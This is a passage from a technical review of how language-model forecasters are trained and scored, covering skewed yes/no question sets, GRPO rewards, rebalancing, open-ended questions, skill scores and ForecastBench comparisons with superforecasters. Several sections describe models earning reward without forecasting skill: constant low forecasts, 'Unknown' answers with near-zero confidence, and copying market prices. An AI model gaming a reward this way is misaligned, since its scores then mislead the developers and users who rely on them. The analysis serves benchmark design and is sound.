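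Answer length bears on Lee and colleagues' concern that a model can earn reward without sound reasoning. The untrained model wrote about 660 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. After training, it wrote about 450 with the logarithmic reward, 1,090 with the Brier reward and 2,690 with Beta(8,8). The two models with the longest answers had the largest gains in information, and the model with the logarithmic reward had the smallest. Five runs are too few to establish a link between length and information gained, but a model can improve its score while writing less reasoning.

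GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the best constant forecast, so its results are limited evidence about a weaker model that reaches the base rate as it improves. Turtel and colleagues note that their findings may depend on the base rate, especially for Beta(2,8).

### Events with several possible outcomes

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, of which 383 were yes/no questions and the rest had more options. The model searched for news and forecast each event on several dates before it was decided. For events with several options, the natural trivial forecast gives every option the same chance. This scored 0.771 on the test, where lower is better. The untrained model was only slightly better at 0.731, and training lowered its score to 0.626.

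Most of this gain cannot come from a better average level. The share of forecasts in which the option the model rated most likely was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. When an event has several options, making all forecasts more or less confident does not change which option ranks first. On yes/no questions, a lower average level can change a forecast from "yes" to "no", but only 40 of the 230 test events were of this type. The paper does not report separate results for them, so it is unclear how much discrimination improved on yes/no questions.

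The experiment with exchanged news articles supports this. Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the trained model to four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with these articles than with those found by the untrained model. A habit of guessing near a certain probability cannot pass from one model to another through a set of articles, so training must have improved the search itself.

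The results without any articles look more like a trivial forecast. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every option the same chance, and the trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal chances. Training may have taught the model little more than to stop making confident guesses when it had no news. That is sensible, and it did not carry over to forecasts with evidence. The trained model scored 0.628 with the articles it had found.

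Training on several dates per event also helped. When Ye and colleagues used only one date per event, the score worsened from 0.626 to 0.668. The extra dates added no new outcomes, but they gave the model different amounts of evidence about the same event. The benefit was greatest more than two weeks before the event closed.

Their test of dividing by the standard deviation shows that a model can get a score similar to a trivial forecaster's without making trivial forecasts. The table gives the results after 39 training steps. The second-to-last column gives unreadable answers the worst possible score, 2, and the last column leaves them out.

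| Reward | Division | Unreadable answers (of 3,188) | Brier score | Readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | 0.714 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | 0.672 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Logarithmic | No | 13 | 0.687 | 0.682 |

With the Brier reward, about half of the damage came from unreadable answers. With the logarithmic reward, nearly all of it came from bad probabilities, and the model did no better than a forecast of equal chances. The division hardly changed how often the model chose the correct option, so the problem was overconfidence rather than a collapse to equal chances.

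### The missing experiment

None of the four studies varied only the share of "no" answers in training, and no other forecasting study appears to have done so, so there is no direct test of whether skew causes collapse. Comparing the existing studies can't answer the question because they differ in too many other ways. GPT-OSS-120B did not collapse when trained on a set with 27% "yes" answers. Levy's models did collapse, but they were much smaller and trained on a set of unknown skew, with different evidence and a different version of GRPO.

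Studies of other tasks show that skewed answers can distort what a language model learns. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning for a model that judges whether solutions to problems are correct. It calculates that the model had an incentive to reject correct solutions because most solutions were wrong throughout training. The calculation applies to rewards for right and wrong verdicts, and a proper score for probabilities would not create quite the same incentive.

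*Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports results closer to the trivial forecast. Language models were trained to predict yes/no facts from databases, such as whether a user will be active on a website, a task in which only 5% of the training examples were positive. On tasks this skewed, the models usually reached very high accuracy but a rather low AUC, much as a forecaster would by nearly always answering "no". The models were trained directly on the correct answers, without reinforcement learning, and the paper does not compare the same task at different levels of skew.

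## Does rebalancing the questions help?

To counter skew, developers can make "yes" and "no" count equally by dropping surplus "no" questions, giving "yes" outcomes more weight, or adding questions with the opposite answer. They can also keep only questions whose outcome is uncertain, or replace yes/no questions with open-ended ones. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for the yes/no methods applied to the first section's 1,000 questions, where 900 events have a true chance of 5% and 100 have a true chance of 55%. The last column is the gap between the scores of the best constant forecast and the best possible forecasts.

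| Method | Questions | Share of "yes" | Best constant forecast | Best possible forecasts | Left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.0675 | 0.0225 |
| Drop 800 "no" questions | 200 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.176 | 0.074 |
| Weight both outcomes equally | 1,000 | 10%, counted as 50% | 0.25 | 0.176 | 0.074 |
| Add a reversed copy of each question | 2,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0675 | 0.1825 |
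| Keep only chances between 10% and 90% | 100 | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |

Every method removes the score of 0.09 for repeating one number. The methods differ in which forecasts they train a forecaster to make and in what the forecaster must know to get the remaining gain.

### Dropping questions or weighting outcomes

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) describes the usual way to drop examples in machine learning, which is to keep all examples of the rarer outcome and a random selection of the others. People do this because very large datasets take a long time to train on, and because some models neglect the rarer outcome when it is very rare.

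For the 1,000 questions, this means keeping all 100 "yes" questions and one in nine of the 900 "no" questions. Among the unlikely events, all 45 "yes" questions and 95 of the 855 "no" questions remain, so 32% resolve "yes". Among the likelier events, all 55 "yes" questions and 5 of the 45 "no" questions remain, so 92% resolve "yes". The Brier score rewards probabilities that match how often questions in the set resolve "yes", so a model trained on this smaller set learns to answer 32% and 92%.

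The change is easier to describe in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Removing eight of every nine "no" answers multiplies the odds by nine, from 1/19 to 9/19 for the unlikely events and from 11/9 to 11 for the likelier ones.

Weighting has the same effect without discarding any questions. If each "yes" counts nine times as much as each "no", a forecast p for an event with true chance r has an expected penalty of

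9r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

This is smallest when 9r(1 − p) = (1 − r)p, or

p/(1 − p) = 9 × r/(1 − r)

For a base rate b, the factor is (1 − b)/b. It is nine at a base rate of 10% but only about 2.4 at 29%, which is closer to the base rates of the real question sets measured earlier.

| True chance | Best report after balancing, base rate 10% | Best report after balancing, base rate 29% |
|---|---|---|
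| 5% | 32% | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | 21% |
| 55% | 92% | 75% |

The distorted forecasts do badly on the original questions. Answering 32% when the true chance is 5% gives an expected Brier score of 0.121, and answering 92% when it is 55% gives 0.382. The average is 0.9 × 0.121 + 0.1 × 0.382 = 0.147, much worse than the 0.09 for always answering 10%, even though the model has learned exactly which events are more likely and its AUC is still 0.75.

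Dividing the odds of each forecast by nine restores the forecasts of 5% and 55% and the score of 0.0675. This requires developers to know the base rate of the questions the model will be asked in use. The division also magnifies small errors in high forecasts. It turns 90% into 50%, 95% into 68% and 99% into 92%, so if a model answers in steps of five points, none of its adjusted forecasts can fall between 50% and 68%.

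Medical statisticians, who face the same problem with rare diseases, have tested these methods far more thoroughly than forecasting researchers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the field, reports that van den Goorbergh and colleagues balanced the data for a simple statistical model in several ways, all of which made the model strongly overestimate risks without improving its AUC. C. Yang and colleagues found much the same with 1,566 prediction models built on four health databases. Balancing did help the models detect more of the rare cases, but lowering the probability at which a model raises an alarm worked just as well.

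The evidence on repairing the probabilities is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that a correction like the division by nine works after dropping examples. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Carriero and colleagues could not always repair the damage by recalibrating the forecasts. These studies trained models directly on the outcomes, so they offer only indirect evidence about language models that learn from rewards. The odds distortion applies to both kinds of training because it follows from the scoring rule.

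### Does balancing make it easier to learn?

Balancing the questions removes the easy gain from learning the base rate, but the slow, difficult part of training is learning from evidence about individual events.

In the earlier example, a clue raised an event's chance from 10% to 20%, and a model already forecasting the base rate needed about 64 questions with the clue to learn from it. With equal weights it still needs about 64, because the weights magnify the signal and the noise by the same factor. Dropping "no" questions makes each remaining question more informative, so 23 are enough. But only 29% of the questions with the clue remain, so developers would have to start with about 80. Dropping questions can therefore save computing time, but it wastes outcomes, which take months to arrive. Balancing FutureSearch's generated set this way would discard 622 of its 1,494 resolved questions.

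Weighting outcomes has no effect with the original version of GRPO. All rollouts on a question share its outcome, so the weight multiplies all their rewards by the same number. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels the weight. Weighting can work only if developers remove this division.

### Reversed questions

A developer can also add a reversed copy of every question. For example, they would pair "Will Ukraine regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024?" with "Will Ukraine fail to regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024?" Exactly one question in each pair resolves "yes", so half of the full set does, whatever the base rate of the originals.

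Adding reversed copies of the questions does not distort the probabilities, because the developer adds them without looking at the outcomes. An event with a 5% chance still has a 5% chance under the original wording and a 95% chance under the reversed one, and those forecasts still get the best expected Brier score. Reversing a random half of the questions, without keeping the originals, works the same way.

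But the status-quo outcome stays predictable, as with the questions about ministers. A forecaster who gives 10% to every original and 90% to every copy still scores 0.09, which is 88% of the way from 0.25 to the best possible score.

Adding reversed copies of the questions can make a forecaster look better even if it gives every original question the same 10% forecast. Its AUC is 0.5 on the originals alone but 0.90 on the combined set, because most "yes" answers in that set belong to reversed questions, which it forecasts at 90%. AUC is therefore more informative when researchers calculate it separately for each wording.

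The reversed copies do correct a habit of answering low to everything. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the requirement that the two probabilities add up to 100% into a negation test. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts. If p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast for its opposite, the measure is

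−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero when the two forecasts, p and q, add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the limit for passing the test. A model that answers 10% to both questions scores 1.02, about a hundred times the limit. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the limit on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of those from news articles.

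Passing the test is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes. In their study, forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores on questions from platforms (a correlation of 0.60) but worse scores on the news questions (−0.36). They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting each one, in up to four rounds, to agree better with the forecast for the opposite question. The forecasts became much more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

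### Altered questions

Altered questions add new outcomes, unlike reversed copies, because each is about a different event. For example, a news report that schools are closing in Nevada could lead to a question about Nevada, which resolves "yes", and an altered question about Washington, which probably resolves "no". Adding altered questions counters the lean towards "yes" in questions written from news after the event. The consistency study used this method for its 2,621 news questions. A language model changed the people, places or other key details in a question, and an AI search service supplied the answer, with an error rate below 5% in the study's own checks.

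A set of this kind can be perfectly balanced and still reward a forecaster who knows nothing about the future. The reported event keeps its odd details, and the altered event may combine details that don't quite fit together, so a forecaster can guess the answer to either question from its wording.

In their paper on evaluation pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without any news. They balanced the yes/no questions first, so always giving the same answer would score 50%, compared with the model's accuracy of over 80%, mentioned earlier, on the questions of Dai and colleagues. The paper's appendix gives a figure only for the version with four options, where accuracy was up to 80% and guessing would score 25%. On questions from forecasting platforms, the model's accuracy was only 55% (Metaculus)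 and 59% (Manifold), so the high accuracy on the news questions comes from the way they were made.

A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% probability to its chosen answer has a Brier score of 0.16. This is much better than the best constant forecast, which scores 0.25, and reinforcement learning would reward the whole improvement. Better question writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the pitfalls study rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and improved instructions, DeBERTa was still right 55% of the time.

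Developers can't undo the damage with a formula either. The closest parallel in the medical studies is SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* finds that the formula that corrects for dropped examples fails after SMOTE, because the artificial examples change what a typical case looks like as well as how often it occurs. Invented questions probably have the same effect.

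### Keeping only uncertain questions

Developers can also leave out questions whose answers are nearly certain. Bosse and colleagues asked a language model to reject questions with an "almost certainly true or false" answer. Such a filter doesn't necessarily balance the answers, since only 29.1% of their final questions resolved "yes".

Filtering by market price is more precise. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, kept Polymarket questions only if the price was between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. This left 2,113 questions for training and 265 for testing.

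Selecting questions by their price on the forecast date uses only information that a forecaster could have known, so it doesn't distort the true chances, but selecting by a later price does. Suppose an event has a 5% chance on the forecast date, and the developer keeps the question only if the price is near 50% a month later. Most such events will have become less likely by then, so their questions are dropped. About half of the remaining questions resolve "yes", so the model learns to answer 50% where 5% was correct. Dropping questions because they resolved "no" is an extreme case of the same mistake, since it selects by the outcome itself.

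Another drawback of selecting questions by uncertainty is that it makes the remaining questions more alike. In the set of 1,000, a filter from 10% to 90% keeps only the 100 events with a 55% chance, so always answering 55% is the best possible forecast. Real prices vary more, but they still leave little room to improve on a constant forecast. If true chances are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a forecaster who knows every one of them scores 0.237, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

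Afifi and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to search for evidence and forecast, without showing it the market price. They report that it beat every leading model they tested. The table adds a constant forecast of 50%, the value they gave to unanswered questions.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced from 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
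| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 |

None of the models beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. On the full set, the trained model fell short by only 0.004, which is too little to mean much, but in this sample it did clearly worse on the most uncertain questions. Training did reduce the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raise the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. But the filter had made 50% a reasonable answer to almost every question, so always answering 50% replaced always giving a low probability as the trivial forecast that scores well.

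Bosse and colleagues instructed their language model to prefer questions on which more research should lead to a different forecast, which suggests a better criterion than closeness to 50%. Their instructions describe a coin toss as a bad question because a forecaster can only give the base rate. A contested election meets the criterion, even if it has the same 50% chance as a coin toss. The criterion is difficult to apply, however, because no price measures how much a forecaster could learn.

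### Open-ended questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) largely replace yes/no questions with open-ended ones, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one answer and the probability that it is right. A model that gave the same name for every question would almost never be right.

They argue that incorrect reasoning has a 50% chance of getting a yes/no question right, so training often reinforces it. That figure is right for a balanced set or for a model that guesses at random. On a skewed set, bad reasoning that consistently leads to "no" is right 71% of the time at a base rate of 29%, and 90% of the time at a base rate of 10%. A proper score makes up for this on average, but most individual updates still strengthen the bad reasoning.

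Chandak and colleagues built a training set called OpenForesight from about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. They had DeepSeek-V3 write three questions for each article, then had Llama 4 Maverick discard invalid questions and choose the best one per article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, so Llama rewrote them, and the researchers used a text search to remove any that still did. They also removed questions that had numerical answers or resolved before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

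The filtering mattered. The language model Qwen3-8B made worse forecasts after training on 30,000 questions with leaked answers left in. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters worked better than training on 30,000 that had only had leaked answers removed. The first result fits the concern about altered questions, since a model that can find the answer in the wording can answer correctly without learning to forecast.

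### A trivial answer to open-ended questions

Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model chooses the answer that it then assigns a probability to. If the reward were only the negative Brier score of that probability, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding one point for a correct answer. If the answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is

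c − [c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q²] = 2cq − q²

The best report is q = c, which earns c². Since c² increases with c, the model does best to choose the most likely answer and state its true confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score would not work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, which is less than the zero earned by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

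On hard questions, c² is very small. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.0025, almost the same as giving up. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which is the open-ended equivalent of a constant low forecast. They then added another point for a correct answer, which raises the best expected reward to c + c², or 0.0525 for the same guess, and leaves the best report at q = c. With the new reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without making the probability score worse.

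### What open-ended training teaches

Chandak and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question by training Qwen3-8B on sets of equal size. The open-ended score in the table is the average of 2q − q² for correct answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the model's reported confidence. Higher is better, and a model that always reports 0% confidence scores zero.

| Training questions | Open-ended score | Better on Metaculus yes/no questions? |
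|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Not applicable |
| 20,000 yes/no (Manifold) | 0.004 | Yes |
| 20,000 open-ended (*Forbes* articles) | 0.086 | No |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Yes |

Each kind of training mainly improved forecasts on the kind of question it used. The comparison does not isolate the effect of skew, because the two sets also differ in topic, source and age. The Manifold markets go back five years, so some of the outcomes may have been in the model's training data. Chandak and colleagues don't give the share of "yes" answers, so part of the gain on Metaculus could come from the average forecast moving closer to that share.

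A plausible reason why open-ended training did not carry over is that questions written from news of an event usually assume that the event will happen. The question about Ukraine's prime minister, for example, assumes that parliament will confirm someone by the deadline. A model trained on such questions learns to predict who or where, but rarely whether anything will happen, which is what yes/no questions test.

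The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was therefore trained on the 52,183 open-ended questions and then on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On 302 open-ended test questions from May to August 2025, it had a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, and was right more often than the still larger Qwen3-235B. Accuracy improved along with the probabilities, which is good evidence that the method teaches more than a trivial answer.

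The results on yes/no questions are less clear. On 449 Metaculus questions, OpenForecaster-8B beat several larger models but not GPT-OSS-120B. Chandak and colleagues use 50% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.25 as baselines, but these are too easy to beat if the 449 questions are as skewed as Metaculus questions in general.

The model also did worse after training on the negation test, which checks whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Its average violation rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, although its consistency improved on most of the other checks. The violation scores don't show whether the sums are now too high or too low. If they are too low, the 2,000 yes/no questions at the end of training may have taught the model to answer low.

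## Does scoring against a baseline remove the reward for trivial forecasts?

Researchers can also leave the questions as they are and compare each forecaster with a trivial one. The usual measure is the skill score, the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the Brier score of a baseline forecaster:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Perfect foresight gives 100%, matching the baseline gives zero, and doing worse gives a negative number.

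Whether scoring against a baseline removes the reward for trivial forecasts depends on the baseline. In the first section's set of 1,000 questions, 900 events have a 5% chance and 100 have a 55% chance, so the base rate is 10%. Always answering 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, which is a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64% against a baseline of always answering 50%, but 0% against the base rate. A forecaster who knows every true chance scores 0.0675, the best anyone can do on average without knowing how the events will turn out. That is a skill of 73% against the first baseline and only 25% against the second.

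The difference is just as clear with real models. The six models that Li and colleagues tested on recent Polymarket questions have skill scores of 6% to 27% against a baseline of 50%, but −8% to 15% against the base rate.

### Baselines by type of question and by market price

Even the base rate can be too easy to beat. The 25% skill in the example comes entirely from telling two types of question apart, which may take no insight into individual events. In the sample of 40 ForecastBench questions about conflicts, a forecaster who knew only the separate rates for ordinary and tenfold increases would have a skill of 14% against the overall base rate.

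A stricter baseline gives each type of question its own rate, and a market price is even stricter. Suppose careful research could divide the 100 likelier events into 50 with an 85% chance and 50 with a 25% chance, and market traders have done this research. The table shows the skill of three forecasters against each baseline.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Against 50% | Against the base rate | Against each type's rate | Against the market price |
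|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 64% | 0% | −33% | −54% |
| Knows the two types | 0.0675 | 73% | 25% | 0% | −15% |
| Has done the research | 0.0585 | 77% | 35% | 13% | 0% |

Using a separate baseline for each question type requires someone to choose the types, and types with few questions give unreliable rates. If researchers calculate a type's rate from the same answers they use for scoring, the baseline has an unfair advantage. For the 11 cryptocurrency questions in Nel's study, this advantage is about 0.018 on the Brier score, nearly half the margin by which the constant forecast beat Claude Opus 4.5.

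Using a market price as the baseline avoids the choice of types because every question has its own price. But scoring against that price measures only whether the forecaster knows something that traders don't, so the forecaster in the bottom row gets no credit for knowing a great deal about the events.

Score differences between a forecaster and a good market price are also small. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, puts the likely advantage over a well-calibrated market at 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. If a forecaster correctly departs from the price by ten percentage points on questions near 50%, the average gain is 0.1² = 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between questions. The average gain reaches twice its standard error after about 400 independent questions.

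### Dividing by the baseline's score

Skill scores don't make different question sets comparable. MacKay compares a location where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. The baselines score 0.25 and 0.09, so an improvement of 0.01 adds 4 percentage points of skill at the first location and 11 at the second. MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments in which events happen at different rates.

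The division can also make a proper score improper if the baseline's score depends on the outcome. Suppose a program calculates the skill separately for each question, with a baseline of 10%. The baseline scores 0.01 if the answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes", so the division makes errors on "no" questions count 81 times as much. If p is the forecast and r the true chance, the best report satisfies

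p/(1 − p) = (1/81) × r/(1 − r)

The score is meant to remove the reward for guessing low, but it would reward forecasts far below the true chance. The best report would be 0.14% for an event with a true chance of 10%, and 1.5% for one with a true chance of 55%.

Averaging both Brier scores over many questions before dividing makes this distortion small. Subtracting the forecaster's score from the baseline's removes it, because the forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a companion to *Foresight Arena*, reports a proof that Foresight Arena's measure of advantage over the market is strictly proper.

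### Subtraction does not change the ranking

If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting a baseline changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The first section's forecaster with partial knowledge, who correctly picked 30 of the 100 likelier events, scores −0.0025 against the base rate and still ranks below one who always answers 10%, whose score is 0. The baseline does help readers see that the leader has no skill.

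A preprint by Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), proves that when forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by their advantage over the market price gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The two rankings of models matched exactly in all 25 rounds of ForecastBench that the preprint examined. If forecasters answer different questions, the rankings can differ, but only because some forecasters had easier questions.

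The preprint proposes another measure, based on two statistical models. The first predicts outcomes from the market price alone, and the second also uses the forecaster's probability. The forecaster's score is how much better the second model fits. A forecaster gains nothing by copying the price, or by repeating a constant if the first model already includes a constant term.

By this measure, leading language models added about 0.001 to the average logarithmic score, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, added about 0.09, though this figure comes from 23 people in a single round. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems of its own. The measure is far too noisy to rank individual models, since rankings from two random halves of the questions hardly agreed. It also ignores whether the stated probabilities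 are calibrated, so it can only supplement the Brier score.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench first ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. If a model skipped a question from a forecasting platform, Karger and colleagues used the crowd's forecast instead, so that nobody could gain by copying it from the platform's website. Skipping therefore earned the same score as copying. According to Dominus, a missing forecast now counts as 50%.

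Plain scores became unsuitable once forecasters no longer answered the same questions. The superforecasters took part only in July 2024, and newer models answer later questions. The benchmark has therefore adjusted scores for difficulty since October 2025, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain. The method depends on the type of question:

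- For market questions, which come from forecasting platforms, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's.
- For dataset questions, which templates generate from public statistics, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. It estimates both from all forecasters' results.

If a market question is priced at 3% and resolves "no", a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent. But the market price scores 0.0009, so the forecast is slightly worse than the baseline after adjustment. If prices equal the true chances, always answering 10% does worse than the price by, on average, the squared difference between the two. A constant forecast therefore gets no credit for easy questions.

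In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced a new scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. At the time, the superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. The formula alone does not correct for skew. On the 1,000 questions, without adjusting for difficulty, always answering 10% would score 70%, and answering with each question's true probability would score 74%.

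Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 0%. With ten or more independent questions, the best report is very close to the true belief. The index doesn't change the rankings, because ForecastBench applies the formula only after averaging.

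### The score for copying the price

Many entrants' prompts include a market price recorded ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

Dominus calculated what copying earns. The table gives results on market questions as of 11 August 2026.

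| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the forecast date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best named AI system | 76.6 |

When they aren't given the price, ForecastBench's own models barely beat always answering 50%. Their index of 51.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235, and a constant forecast would do better on any set in which fewer than 38% of the questions resolve "yes". None of the question sets from Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket in the table of base rates exceeds that share. When the models are given the price, they do much better, but still worse than if they had copied it.

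Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price on the forecast date. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters looked better than the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers these uncorrected tests fair because other people had already singled out the two entries. That argument is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it ranked high on largely the same questions.

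The published index also moves when nobody's forecasts have changed. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted scores before applying the formula. As the question pool became harder, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

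In early July 2026, the superforecasters still led the overall ranking with a score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, whose own model scored 67.7. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Its test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

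Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already criticised such comparisons in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It points out that humans and current models have not answered the same questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. AI developers also know the sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them. The superforecasters worked under time pressure and without teams, although earlier research had found that teamwork improves their forecasts. In July, the company's *Not So Fast* added that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices.

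The institute had listed the first problem among its caveats, and it plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects little from a round with the same design. The figures from Dominus partly address the concern about copying, since Cassi would have scored about four points lower if it had only copied prices, even live ones. The superforecasters also saw prices on all 90 of their market questions, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Cassi may still rely heavily on prices and add a little to them, which is a smaller achievement than forecasting as well from evidence alone.

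Subtracting the market's score also adjusts imperfectly for question difficulty. Dominus found that as questions get harder, other forecasters' errors rise only about two thirds as fast as the market's, so these forecasters look better relative to the market on hard questions. In this case the effect on the superforecasters' score was negligible.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Metaculus uses two relative scores, both versions of the logarithmic score. Its baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores zero. On the 1,000 questions, a forecaster who always answered 10% would average 53 points, and one who gave the true probability for every question would average 64.

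The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of the other forecasters' scores, so the reward for a constant forecast depends on who else takes part. On the same questions, always answering 10% earns 37 points against rivals who always answer 50%, but loses 8 points against rivals who know the true chances.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) ranks people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where users choose which questions to answer. To stop users from gaining by choosing easy questions, it subtracts the question's average Brier score from each user's score and divides by the standard deviation of scores on that question.

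This is the same arithmetic as in the original GRPO and creates the same incentive to exaggerate. If an event has a true chance of 10% and the crowd's forecasts cluster around that figure, a user who reports 0% instead of 10% can expect gains about four times as large as the losses.

### Baselines in the training reward

GRPO compares a model's rollouts on the same question, so a baseline has no effect there either. Let R be the reward of one rollout, M the average reward in its group, and A the baseline's Brier score on that question. Adding A to every reward raises the average to M + A, and the advantage becomes

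(R + A) − (M + A) = R − M

In the earlier example, four forecasts ranged from 10% to 40% on a question that resolved "no". Scoring them against a market price of 15% would add 0.15² = 0.0225 to each reward and to their average, so all four advantages would stay the same.

Any baseline cancels, including the base rate, a question type's own rate or the market price, as long as developers add the same amount to every rollout. If they don't add it to answers without a readable probability, the baseline changes how those answers compare with the rest.

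The original version of GRPO also cancels any positive factor that multiplies all the rewards on a question, just as it cancels outcome weights. The skill score combines both changes, since it divides the Brier score by the baseline's and subtracts the result from 1. Using it as the reward with the original GRPO therefore produces exactly the same training as using the plain Brier score.

In methods that do not compare rollouts in groups, such as PPO, subtracting a market baseline leaves the average update the same but can reduce noise. When an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecast scores very badly, and so does the market. Subtracting the market's score leaves a reward that depends mostly on the difference between the forecast and the price.

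Without the division by the standard deviation, the choice of question weights matters. The next table shows the share of the possible gain over always answering 50% that a constant forecast achieves, assuming that prices equal the true chances in the 1,000 questions. The market price is m, and its expected Brier score is m(1 − m).

| Weight of each question | Share of the gain from a constant forecast |
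|---|---|
| Equal | 88% |
| Divided by m(1 − m), as in a skill score | 97% |
| Multiplied by m(1 − m) | 55% |

Dividing by the baseline's expected score makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to the 900 unlikely events, where a low constant forecast is nearly right. Multiplying by that score gives more weight to uncertain questions. Unlike weighting by outcome, neither method distorts the probabilities, because the weight depends only on the price on the forecast date and is the same for both outcomes. But neither makes the clues about individual events less noisy.

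### Keeping only the answers that beat the crowd

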